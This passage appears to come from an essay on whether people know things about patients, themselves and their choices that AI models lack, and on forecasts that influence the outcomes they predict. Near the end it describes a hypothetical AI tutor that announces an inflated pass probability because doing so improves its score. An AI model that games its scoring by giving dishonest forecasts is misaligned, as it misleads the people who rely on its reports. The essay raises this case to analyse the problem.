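|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

With a simple cut-off score of 2, the hospital would have admitted almost as many of the patients who needed admission and sent home far more of those who did not. Someone who looked only at this table might conclude that the hospital should replace the doctors' judgement with the score.

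The swap test gave a different result. In the 1,000 closest pairs, the two patients were identical on all nine inputs to the score. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. In the other 956, a swap would have changed nothing, because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or both patients had the same outcome. If the doctors had no extra information, each of the 44 pairs where a swap mattered would be like a coin toss, and 42 heads out of 44 is extraordinarily unlikely. With all 1,808 pairs, including 265 that did not match exactly, the split was 66 to 4.

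The doctors may, for example, have asked whether patients were taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. Or they may simply have looked at exact measurements. The score converts haemoglobin to a six-point scale, so two patients with identical inputs to the score could have had different readings that the doctors could see. Alur and colleagues report similar results when they defined the features in other ways, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

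A more serious problem is that admitting a patient can affect the outcome. A specialist might perform an urgent procedure on an admitted patient whose bleeding would have stopped at home. The hospital's records would then show that this patient needed admission, and the doctor who admitted them would seem to have known it. This problem is reduced because different doctors decided on admission and on the procedure, and because the study also counted discharged patients who had to come back. It is not eliminated, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not allow for decisions that change outcomes.

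The test also does not measure how much the doctors know. They admitted 86% of patients, so most pairs could not show whether they saw the two patients differently. The result does not imply that the hospital should adopt the score and let doctors override it whenever they like. The doctors had extra information, but they admitted about three-quarters of the patients who did not need to be admitted. A formula that used their opinion as one more input might do better than an override.

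### Radiologists and the clinical history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays under four conditions, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was an image classifier whose only input was the X-ray.

Access to the clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, so they made at least some good use of information that the AI lacked. Access to the AI's predictions did not improve their assessments on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions and treated the two as more independent than they were.

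Ignoring this overlap can cause large errors. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are now even, a probability of 50%. If the AI reports a raised risk because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new. But if she treats the report as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches 80%.

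Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. The hospital then loses the benefit of combining the patient's history with the AI's reading of the image, but it avoids the errors that come from combining them badly.

The experiment used an older kind of AI, a classifier that lacked the written clinical history only because it could not read text. A current model that accepts both text and images could read the same history, so the radiologists would lose this part of their information advantage once a hospital supplied the file.

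### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

The evidence is mixed on whether people overrule a model when it is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews several field studies. In one, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could notice that something about the call did not fit the score without knowing why the score was wrong. But Sele and Chugunova found the reverse in another setting, where people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

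Lee and colleagues ran an experiment during the 2021–22 admissions season at a selective American university. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which of two equally accurate models supplied the score admissions officers saw. More than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other. Yet showing officers the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

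This is good evidence that the officers did not simply defer to the score. But officers who ignored it completely would have produced the same result, and there is no correct answer to check their decisions against, so the experiment can't show whether they knew when the score was wrong.

Guo and Spiess cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. They also cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which many judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. These findings are compatible with people having useful private information, since the friend who knew about ten broken legs would also have lowered the average.

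### When the model reads the notes

As models take in more of the record, people have fewer facts that the models lack. A doctor who asks about blood thinners usually writes down the answer, and a model that reads the notes can then use it. If the hospital also records the conversation, the model may have the patient's exact words. The doctor would then have an advantage only in what nobody records, such as how the patient looked when walking in, and in what she has learned since the last update.

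Researchers couldn't match patients on everything such a model reads, because no two sets of notes are the same. But Alur and colleagues point out that their test also works if patients are matched only on a model's prediction. A hospital could pair patients who get the same risk estimate from a current AI and see whether differences in the doctors' decisions still match differences in outcomes. If they did, the doctors would have something to add to that AI's estimate, although researchers would still have to check whether that information was missing from the notes or the AI had failed to use it.

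In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) compared people and AI on 17 prediction problems in fields such as healthcare, insurance and retail. Everyone had the same data, which included tables, images, text and PDFs. Twenty-nine teams, all free to use AI tools, competed for ten days in October 2025. The researchers later tested several AI systems that worked alone. The best of them, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, would have ranked ninth. GPT-5.5, which had one attempt at writing a program for each problem, would have ranked eleventh.

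Luo and colleagues attribute the top teams' lead to human expertise, for example in choosing which features matter in a given industry. That would be an advantage in reasoning rather than private information, because the data were synthetic and the teams had no customers or patients to talk to. But part of the lead may have come from having more time, since the agents had ten minutes per problem and the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions. The study also tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

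### Designs that leave room for what people know

If the AI gives a doctor only a number, she can't tell whether it already reflects what she knows. Guo and Spiess propose that the algorithm instead pick out the few facts about a case that matter most and leave the conclusion to her. She can then combine those facts with her own information. She can also check them against the record more easily than she could check a summary written by a language model.

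The choice of facts matters because people tend not to ask why an algorithm showed them some facts and left out others. A hiring manager who sees three strengths from an application, for example, may assume that everything else is average. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for such "naive" readers. They tested the idea in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home reduced the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts, because some facts mislead a naive reader more than they help. The simulated readers had no private information, so the advantage is still untested for people who have some.

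A more common approach is to explain the model's prediction. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation calculated from the patient's data and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. It can help real doctors who have both only by making them better at using that information. But a doctor who has not seen the model's inputs may learn from an explanation that the inputs did not include the patient's medication.

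The same framework lets researchers look for private information in another way, by estimating the best score anyone could achieve using only the recorded data. In an example about whether to order a biopsy, this score was roughly a quarter higher than that of someone who knew only how common the disease was. If the estimate is sound and doctors reliably beat it, they must be using information outside the data. A lower score doesn't show whether they are, since a doctor may know something important and still make poor use of everything else. The swap test can detect what such a doctor knows.

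## Models that predict a person's own answers

The doctors in the last section knew things the model didn't, partly because their patients had told them. The patient seems to be the real insider on her own feelings and wishes. Companies now build AI simulations of individual people, so we can compare what a model predicts about someone with what she later says and does.

Calling people insiders about their own preferences could mean that they know how they feel now, what they will choose, or what will satisfy them later. A person can know one of these without knowing the others. A smoker who is trying to quit may know exactly how much she wants a cigarette, but wrongly predict that she will refuse the next one and misjudge how much she would enjoy it.

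### Privileged access

"Privileged access" is the philosophical claim that each person can know her own mind in a way that nobody else can. In its strong form, usually traced to Descartes, she cannot be mistaken about her present thoughts and sensations. In a weaker form, she is only usually better placed than anyone else to know them. Comparing a person to a corporate insider requires only the weaker form, since company directors are often wrong about their companies too.

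Gilbert Ryle rejected privileged access in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that we learn about ourselves in much the same way as we learn about other people, and do it better mainly because we have more information. If he was right, a machine that had observed enough of a person's behaviour could catch up with her. But if some of her knowledge comes from a source that only she has, the machine cannot get that knowledge until she reports it.

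### What people get wrong about themselves

The best-known psychological challenge is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers were shown four identical pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

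Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with general theories about why anyone would make them. In several experiments, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Explanations that an outsider can reproduce probably contain little private information.

The paper challenges less than people often assume, because Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows more than observers do about her own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans. A shopper who is wrong about why she prefers a pair of stockings can still be right that she prefers it.

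In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire asked which traits people judge best in themselves. She compared people's ratings of their own personality with ratings by friends and strangers, and checked them all against tests and behaviour in the laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, which others find hard to see. Friends were better judges of intelligence, probably because the wish to think well of ourselves distorts our own ratings. We presumably have at least as much evidence about our own intelligence as our friends do, so their advantage seems to come from better reasoning.

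The evidence suggests that people know their present feelings better than an AI does, but this advantage is hard to measure because researchers usually have to treat the person's own report as the correct answer.

### A two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The interview covered the person's life story, family, work, health, money and politics. The researchers then gave a language model each participant's full transcript and told it to answer new questions as that person would.

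The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Participants answered them after the interview and again two weeks later. The model chose a participant's first answer 68.85% of the time. Participants matched their own first answers 81.25% of the time. The headline figure of 85% comes from dividing one by the other:

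68.85 / 81.25 = 0.847

So 85% is the model's score on this scale, not the share of answers it got right. Random guessing would get 27% of the answers right, which is a score of 33%, and a model that had only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%.

The score can also exceed 100%. If a person answering a question with two options gives her usual answer 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time, at random, her answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that always gives her usual answer is right 90% of the time, so it scores 0.90 / 0.82, or about 110%. If most of the inconsistency in the study was random in this way, a model that knew everyone's usual answers would have been right about 90% of the time, and the 69% accuracy in the study falls further short of that than the score of 85% suggests.

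In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also dropped 27 questions that nearly duplicated questions in the interview, such as one about the person's marital status.

| What the model had | Score relative to consistency, 2024 | Correct answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 71% | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 70% | 59.7% |
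| The interview | 85% | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | – | 72.8% |
| For comparison, the person's own answers two weeks apart | 100% | about 80% |

The newer model predicted 72.4% of answers correctly from the interview across all 177 original questions, about 3.5 percentage points more than its predecessor. The participants, transcripts and questions were the same, so most of that gain probably comes from better reasoning, although other details of the set-up may have contributed. Adding the person's other survey answers raised the newer model's accuracy by another 3.3 points. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells such simulations, so independent tests are especially useful.

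### What the person had already told the model

Much of what the model knew about a person came from that person. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check whether the transcript contained the answer to each of the 150 remaining questions. The transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of them, and stated or implied the answer to 41.4%. For example, if a participant has been on disability benefits for 17 years, the transcript implies that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. The transcripts covered about 70% of the questions on facts and behaviour but only about a quarter of those on political and moral attitudes.

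Even on questions where the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, the model did about 5 points better than one with only demographic facts, so it was doing more than looking up answers. It may have picked up each person's general outlook from the way they described their life. It also needed much less than two hours of conversation. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

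The interviews revealed most about the traits that people judge best in themselves. People stated or implied answers to 84% of the personality questions on neuroticism, which includes anxiety, but only 29% of those on openness to new ideas. What a person knows about her own anxiety may be hard for others to observe, but she reveals much of it in a two-hour interview about her life.

A model given the transcript of a person's interview has her information, though she still has it too, just as an insider's trade gives the market her secret. But the transcript ends on the day of the interview. If she loses her job the following week, she can predict which of the model's answers will be wrong until someone tells it. The model is an incomplete copy of her even on the day of the interview. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every such simulation a "lossy representation" of the person.

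### Digital twins in new studies

A "digital twin" is a simulation of a specific person built from their earlier answers. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from it predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. This appears slightly better than the interview-based simulations.

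*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested these twins on unfamiliar material. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job, and asked their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were on the response scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. They also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with people's for each outcome.

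| What the twin had | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 the same model scored with no information about the person it was imitating. Adding hundreds of the person's answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographic facts alone. The extra answers did make the twins slightly better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others.

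Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, including 0.78 for personality traits, but they compared a simulation's answers with one person's answers across several questions or traits. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people on one question at a time. Suppose Ann answers three questions with 1, 4 and 7, and Ben answers them with 2, 5 and 6. A model that answers 1.5, 4.5 and 6.5 for both of them has a correlation of about 0.99 with each person's answers, but it cannot predict which of them will answer higher on any question. We need the comparison across people to find out whether a model has learned what is distinctive about a person.

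Random variation in people's answers explains some of the weak result, but probably not most of it. If a person's answers to the same question on two occasions correlated at only 0.5, the highest expected correlation for a perfect model would be the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. The twins' correlation would still be far below that.

Changing the language model did not help much either. Peng and colleagues' best set-up reached 0.232, even though they tried models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The twins' answers were also closer to those the same model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they were imitating.

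Park and colleagues found the opposite on the General Social Survey in their 2026 revision. Given both the interview and the survey answers, Opus 5.5 matched the real person's answers on 73% of questions and a generic simulation's on 64%. Models may predict people well on questions close to what those people have already told them and poorly on new ones, which would explain both results. The difference could also come from the newer model, which researchers could test by running it on the 19 new studies.

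### Preferences inferred from traces

Models can also learn about people who have not deliberately told them anything. Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell gave early evidence of this in their 2015 paper *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans*. They trained a model to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 on average with people's own answers, compared with 0.49 for their friends' ratings.

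The computer's accuracy was measured against people's own answers, so this result can't show that its ratings were more accurate than theirs. But the computer's ratings predicted some outcomes in people's lives better than their own ratings did, which challenges self-knowledge more directly. Liking a page is a bit like placing an order with a broker, because both reveal something the person never meant to announce.

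Newer models can use far richer data about a person. Park and colleagues cite work in which a model accurately predicted what someone would do later from a record of their everyday computer activity. But personal facts do not always reveal a preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 saw a user's question, stored memories about the user and two possible replies, and had to say which reply the user had preferred. The users only had to look at the two replies and say which they liked. GPT-5.2 was right 58.1% of the time, barely better than the 55.0% it could have scored by always picking the more popular kind of reply.

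### What people will choose

Behaviour is harder for everyone to predict. Participants in the interview study also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1. The interview-based simulations missed by 0.28 on average, the same as assuming that everybody would make the average choice, and adding survey answers did not help. Nobody had said in the two-hour interviews how they would play such a game, and the transcripts gave a basis for inferring it in only about 5.5% of cases.

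The participants' choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average, so their earlier choices predicted their later ones better than the simulation did. Nobody asked them to predict how they would play, so this measures how consistent people are but not how well they know themselves.

People tend to predict that they will behave better than they do. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a flower at a coming charity sale. About 83% said they would, and 43% did. The students also predicted that 56% of their fellow students would buy one, which was much closer to the actual rate. An observer who knew only how many students usually bought flowers could have predicted that the students' forecasts about themselves would be too high.

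Individual students may still have had useful private information. Those who said no may have been much less likely to buy a flower than those who said yes, and a model could use that difference even though the students were too optimistic overall. An intention is also partly a decision, so a person has some power to make her own forecast come true. But this evidence doesn't show that people generally predict their choices better than a good model would.

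### What people will enjoy

Psychologists have good reasons to doubt that people know what will satisfy them. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews research showing that people overestimate how strongly and how long they will react to future events. In a 2009 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people predicted their enjoyment of an event better when they knew only how a stranger had reacted to it than when they had information about the event itself, although they expected the opposite. A recommender system similarly predicts how someone will react from the reactions of people like her.

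Chen and colleagues tested people against such systems on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by a university laboratory. In 2023 and 2024 the site asked members how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. In 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. The researchers compared these guesses with MovieLens's predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings.

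| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars out of five | Pairs of films put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| All machine forecasts combined, with facts about the film and member | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Recommender based on similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The members clearly did better on the first two measures. On the last, which compares two films rated by the same member, their lead over the trained recommenders could be due to chance.

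To explain where the edge comes from, Chen and colleagues write member i's rating of film m as

y = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generously this member rates films, τ is how well the film suits this member, and ε is chance, such as her mood that evening. A recommender with millions of ratings can estimate q and μ well, but it can learn only the part of τ that the member's earlier ratings reveal. She may also know that the trailer bored her, or that she loves the director's earlier films but never rated them. After the researchers removed the part of the rating that the member's and the film's average ratings could explain, her guess had a correlation of 0.63 with the rest, compared with 0.47 for the best machine's prediction.

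Adding the guess to all the machine information reduced the average squared error by 26%. With MovieLens's prediction and one of the trained recommenders' predictions held fixed, each extra star in the guess went with a rating 0.62 stars higher. Someone who saw both the guess and the machine's forecast could therefore predict, on average, whether the forecast was too high or too low.

Members could have rated films to match their earlier guesses, but the correlation was still 0.69 when at least 30 days separated the guess from the rating. A bigger concern is that only about 2% of the guesses led to a rating, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. The members still did better when Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that rarely led to a rating. This correction works only if the recorded data capture the relevant differences between the films people watched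 and the films they skipped.

People's advantage in predicting their own ratings shrinks as the recommender gets more data. For 238 films, members said "not seen" although they had rated the film at least a month before, and usually years before. These were mostly older, very popular films, and the members had rated far more films than most. The trained recommenders, which were not given these ratings, predicted them slightly better than the members' guesses did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.73 against 0.67.

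The machines that the members competed against were also fairly old-fashioned. None was a language model that could read a plot summary, reviews and an interview with the member. Such a model might infer more of τ from the same member's history, although it still wouldn't have any information about the trailer unless she mentioned it.

The evidence suggests that people have an edge in predicting how much they will enjoy a specific, familiar kind of thing. That edge does not easily extend to predicting whether a new job or a move abroad will make them happy in five years. They have less practice at such predictions, and the experience of others who have made the same change may be a better guide.

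Members were not much better than planners or doctors at telling when their own judgement deserved more weight. Their stated certainty added almost nothing to the forecasts, and the most certain members were somewhat too optimistic. The researchers also could not replace a member's guess about one film with her earlier guesses about others, even similar ones. To get this information, a site has to ask about each film. MovieLens showed its question roughly three million times and got no reply 98.8% of the time.

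## People who learn what has been predicted about them

A person who reads a prediction of what she will do tomorrow can change what she does. If a model predicts that she will take the train, she can make the prediction wrong by driving. Her intentions are an unusual kind of private information, because she decides what she will do as well as knowing it. A finance director who reads that analysts expect a profit of $1 a share, by contrast, can't change what the company earned last quarter.

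### Deciding and predicting

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began her 1957 book *Intention* with the difference between expressing an intention and predicting one's own behaviour. "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. The same sentence can be used for either. A student who says she is going to fail an exam probably means that she is badly prepared, and a friend who has seen her marks can dispute that. But if she means that she plans to fail, her marks are irrelevant, and the friend should ask why she wants to.

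Anscombe also imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man picks up margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. Anscombe called our knowledge of our own intentional actions practical knowledge, and borrowed Thomas Aquinas's description of it as "the cause of what it understands". A forecasting model is in the detective's position, since its output is wrong whenever it doesn't match what the person does.

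A person knows what she will choose only once she has made up her mind. Fink points out in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that someone who already knew the result of her deliberation would have made the decision already. An outside observer could in principle predict her choice while she is still deliberating. A model given data on her past choices may therefore be able to predict on Monday, better than she can, a decision she makes on Tuesday.

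### A contest with a computer that reads brain signals

Electrical activity over the brain's motor areas often starts to change slowly more than a second before a person makes a spontaneous movement. Neuroscientists call this change the readiness potential. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet found that it begins several hundred milliseconds before the time at which people report deciding to move, and some researchers concluded that the brain determines the movement before the person is aware of deciding. If so, a computer that detected the signal could announce the movement and the person would be unable to stop it.

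Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested this with a game in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*. Ten participants each had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. After the light turned green, the participant waited about two seconds, then pressed the button with one foot whenever she liked. She won a point if the light was still green and lost one if it had turned red. Electrodes recorded her brain activity, and a sensor on her calf recorded when the muscle became active.

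In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the brain signals recorded in this stage to train a program to recognise when a movement was coming. In the second and third stages, the program monitored the brain signals and turned the light red when it detected that a movement was coming. In 40% of these trials, it only recorded its prediction and left the light green.

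*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review in which the team describes the experiment, gives the approximate frequency of each outcome. The figures for trials with no visible movement are what remains after subtracting the other outcomes.

| What happened | Random red lights | Red lights set off by brain signals |
|---|---|---|
| Participant pressed while the light was green | about two-thirds | about one-third |
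| Light turned red and she pressed anyway | very rare | about 20% |
| Light turned red and she began to move but stopped | very rare | about 15% |
| Light turned red and she did not visibly move | about one-third | about one-third |

The program halved the participants' rate of winning, so it evidently had some predictive power. But they could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun. They hardly ever moved if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the calf muscle became active. If it turned red later, they began to move, although some stopped before pressing the button. The researchers call this 200-millisecond mark the point of no return. Part of that time must be the delay in seeing and reacting to the light, so the result does not show that the brain had made an irrevocable decision at that moment.

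The silent trials help rule out the possibility that the program never detected a movement early enough for people to cancel it. In those trials, many of the program's predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement. When the program turned the light red instead, people almost never moved more than 200 milliseconds after the light changed. In the trials with no visible movement, the researchers also found a second brain signal that normally accompanies preparation to move. This signal was absent when the light had turned red at random in the first stage. At least some participants had therefore begun to prepare a movement and then cancelled it, although other trials without movement may have been false alarms.

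An early prediction could therefore come true if it stayed hidden but fail if the program revealed it by turning the light red. The comparison is imperfect because silent trials continued until the participant pressed the button. She was certain to press it eventually, so only the timing of her press tested the prediction.

The readiness potential may also be less useful for predicting movement than it seems. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed 15 people nature photographs. In some trials the participant pressed a button to see the next photograph, and in others it appeared automatically after a similar delay. Programs that analysed the brain signals could reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial only from about 100 milliseconds before the button press. The journal's reviewers thought the study might have been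 too small to detect weaker differences earlier on. If the finding holds, the early activity shows that a person might move soon, but she hasn't yet decided whether she will.

### What a scientist could tell you about your own brain

The brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that even a perfect science of the brain would leave people with something to decide. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), MacKay imagines a scientist who can use the state of a man's brain to calculate what he is about to choose. The scientist writes a complete description of that brain. If the man reads and believes it, his brain changes, and the description is out of date. So the man would be wrong to believe it, even though it was correct while the scientist kept it to himself. MacKay calls the choice "logically indeterminate" for the man making it.

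In MacKay's argument, believing the description is enough to change the man's brain, whether or not he wants to prove the scientist wrong. But because the argument relies on that change, it is less relevant to ordinary predictions, which are much less detailed. If you tell someone who loves porridge that she will have porridge for breakfast, her brain will change a little, but she will probably still have porridge.

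MacKay accepted that a scientist could sometimes allow for the effect of his words. Reading about your breathing may make you breathe faster, but the scientist could calculate this and write down the rate at which you will breathe after reading the note. MacKay thought such a correction was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description. It may well be possible for a simple prediction about behaviour, however, unless the person is determined to defy it.

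### The agent who wants to prove the prediction wrong

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers a person he calls "contrapredictive" because she cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options.

Scriven proposed a demonstration that people can defy a prediction they have heard. Someone predicts aloud whether a man will turn his head left or right, and the man turns it the other way. Repeating this addresses the objection that he could not have defied a predictor who knew everything about him. Even a guess has a one-in-two chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied the right prediction at least once.

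Scriven then made a bolder claim, that the agent can defeat a prediction without hearing it. If she has all the information the predictor has and can do the same calculation before she has to choose, she can work out the prediction and do something else. A rational predictor would know this, so his information can't support any prediction. Scriven distinguished this case from an ordinary secret prediction, which someone has been able to make.

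In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that Scriven assumed in this second argument, without saying so, that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including any calculation she makes about him, and she has to work out his calculation, including the part about her. The more either of them calculates, the more the other may have to, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both can finish.

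Suppose the predictor and the agent have equally fast machines, and each needs at least an hour more computing time than the other has. If the predictor has 12 hours and the agent has 10, he finishes and she does not, so she doesn't know what prediction to defy, and his prediction comes true. If she has 12 hours and he has 10, he can only guess. If they have 10 hours each, neither finishes, and no other pair of times would let both finish.

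Scriven wanted to show that one agent could escape every possible predictor. For any predictor there may be an agent with enough time to escape him, but that does not imply that the same agent could escape them all. Any agent may also face a predictor with enough time to predict her. Giving the agent unlimited time would not fix the argument, because a predictor with unlimited time could keep calculating as long as she did, and she would never choose.

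A person who tries to reconstruct the prediction of a much faster computer will probably run out of time. She can still defy a prediction that the computer announces, because she only has to read it. Lewis and Richardson accept this, and add that the predictor gains nothing by calculating how she will react and reversing his prediction, because she will defy whichever one he announces.

### Why no announced probability is accurate

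The problem remains if the forecaster announces a probability instead of a definite prediction. Let p be the announced probability that she will do A, and suppose that she does A only if p is below one half. Write f(p) for the actual probability that she does A after hearing the announcement:

f(p) = 1 if p < 0.5

f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 0.5

An announced probability p is accurate only if p = f(p), where f(p) is the probability of the event after p is announced. But f(p) is always 0 or 1, and announcing either value produces the other, so no announcement can be accurate.

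| Announced probability of A | What she does | Error in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A | 100 points too low |
| 30% | A | 70 points too low |
| 49% | A | 51 points too low |
| 50% | Not A | 50 points too high |
| 90% | Not A | 90 points too high |

The best the forecaster can do is announce 50%, which is still 50 points too high, and she always knows the direction of the error.

Someone who hears a forecast of her own choice may, unlike an insider, know nothing that the forecaster doesn't. A forecaster who fully understands how she responds to forecasts can announce a 30% chance that she will do A while being certain, correctly, that she will. It can't correct the announcement, because a different number might make her do something else. One premise of Arbital's short proof was that an AI would correct any bias it knew about. That holds for the AI's beliefs but not always for its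 announcements, so it makes sense to judge epistemic efficiency by what an agent believes after it has made its announcement.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however much the predictions influence them. This is compatible with the example because the proof uses a statistical standard of accuracy, which a forecaster can meet over a series of predictions while getting each one badly wrong. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin every day to decide whether to announce a 49.9% or a 50.1% chance that the person in the example will do A. The person does A on about half of the days, so the forecasts match the overall rate almost exactly. But anyone who hears the day's announcement knows for certain what the person will do, so each forecast is about 50 percentage points off.

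### When people react gradually

There is at least one public prediction that will still be accurate after people react to it, if small changes in the prediction don't cause sudden jumps in their reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved this in *The Predictability of Social Events* for economic predictions, such as price forecasts.

Suppose that 80% of a town's swimmers go to the nearest beach if nobody publishes a forecast. If the council forecasts that F% will go, some people stay away to avoid the crowd, and the percentage who actually go is

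G = 80 − 0.6F

If the council forecasts 80%, only 32% turn up. But a forecast of 50% is right, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. Mathematicians call 50 a fixed point of the reaction, because forecasting 50 produces 50.

A fixed point must exist whenever the reaction to the forecast is continuous. If the council forecasts 0%, turnout can't be lower than the forecast, and if it forecasts 100%, turnout can't be higher. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, turnout minus forecast therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Since it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere. The contrary agent has no fixed point because her behaviour jumps at one half, so f(p) skips the point where it would have equalled p.

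The economist Herbert Simon had used the same mathematics in 1954 to argue that a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast. Scriven objected that even a large group of voters may react suddenly when the predicted winner changes. Suppose 52% of voters prefer Smith, but 4% of all voters will desert her for the underdog if the forecast says she will win. A forecast that she will win leaves her with 48%, and a forecast that she won't leaves her with 52%, so either forecast would be wrong. If only 1% would desert her, a forecast of 51% would be accurate.

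Scriven also noticed that Simon's pollster depends on private information about how people would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one. A rich contrarian could pay for his own poll, learn both, and make the forecast fail.

Later work narrowed the result within economics. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in markets where people trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

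A forecaster may have a reason to announce an inaccurate forecast even when an accurate one is possible. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses this problem for AI systems whose forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose an AI tutor tells a student her chance of passing an exam, and a higher figure encourages her, so that her actual chance is 30% plus half of whatever the tutor announces. An announcement of 60% is exactly right and has an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). An announcement of 100% raises her chance to 80% and has an expected score of 0.20. A tutor that optimizes its score will therefore announce 100%, which is 20 points too high, and anyone who knows how it is scored can predict the direction of that error. The less honest forecast scores better because it makes the result less uncertain.

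### Predictions kept secret

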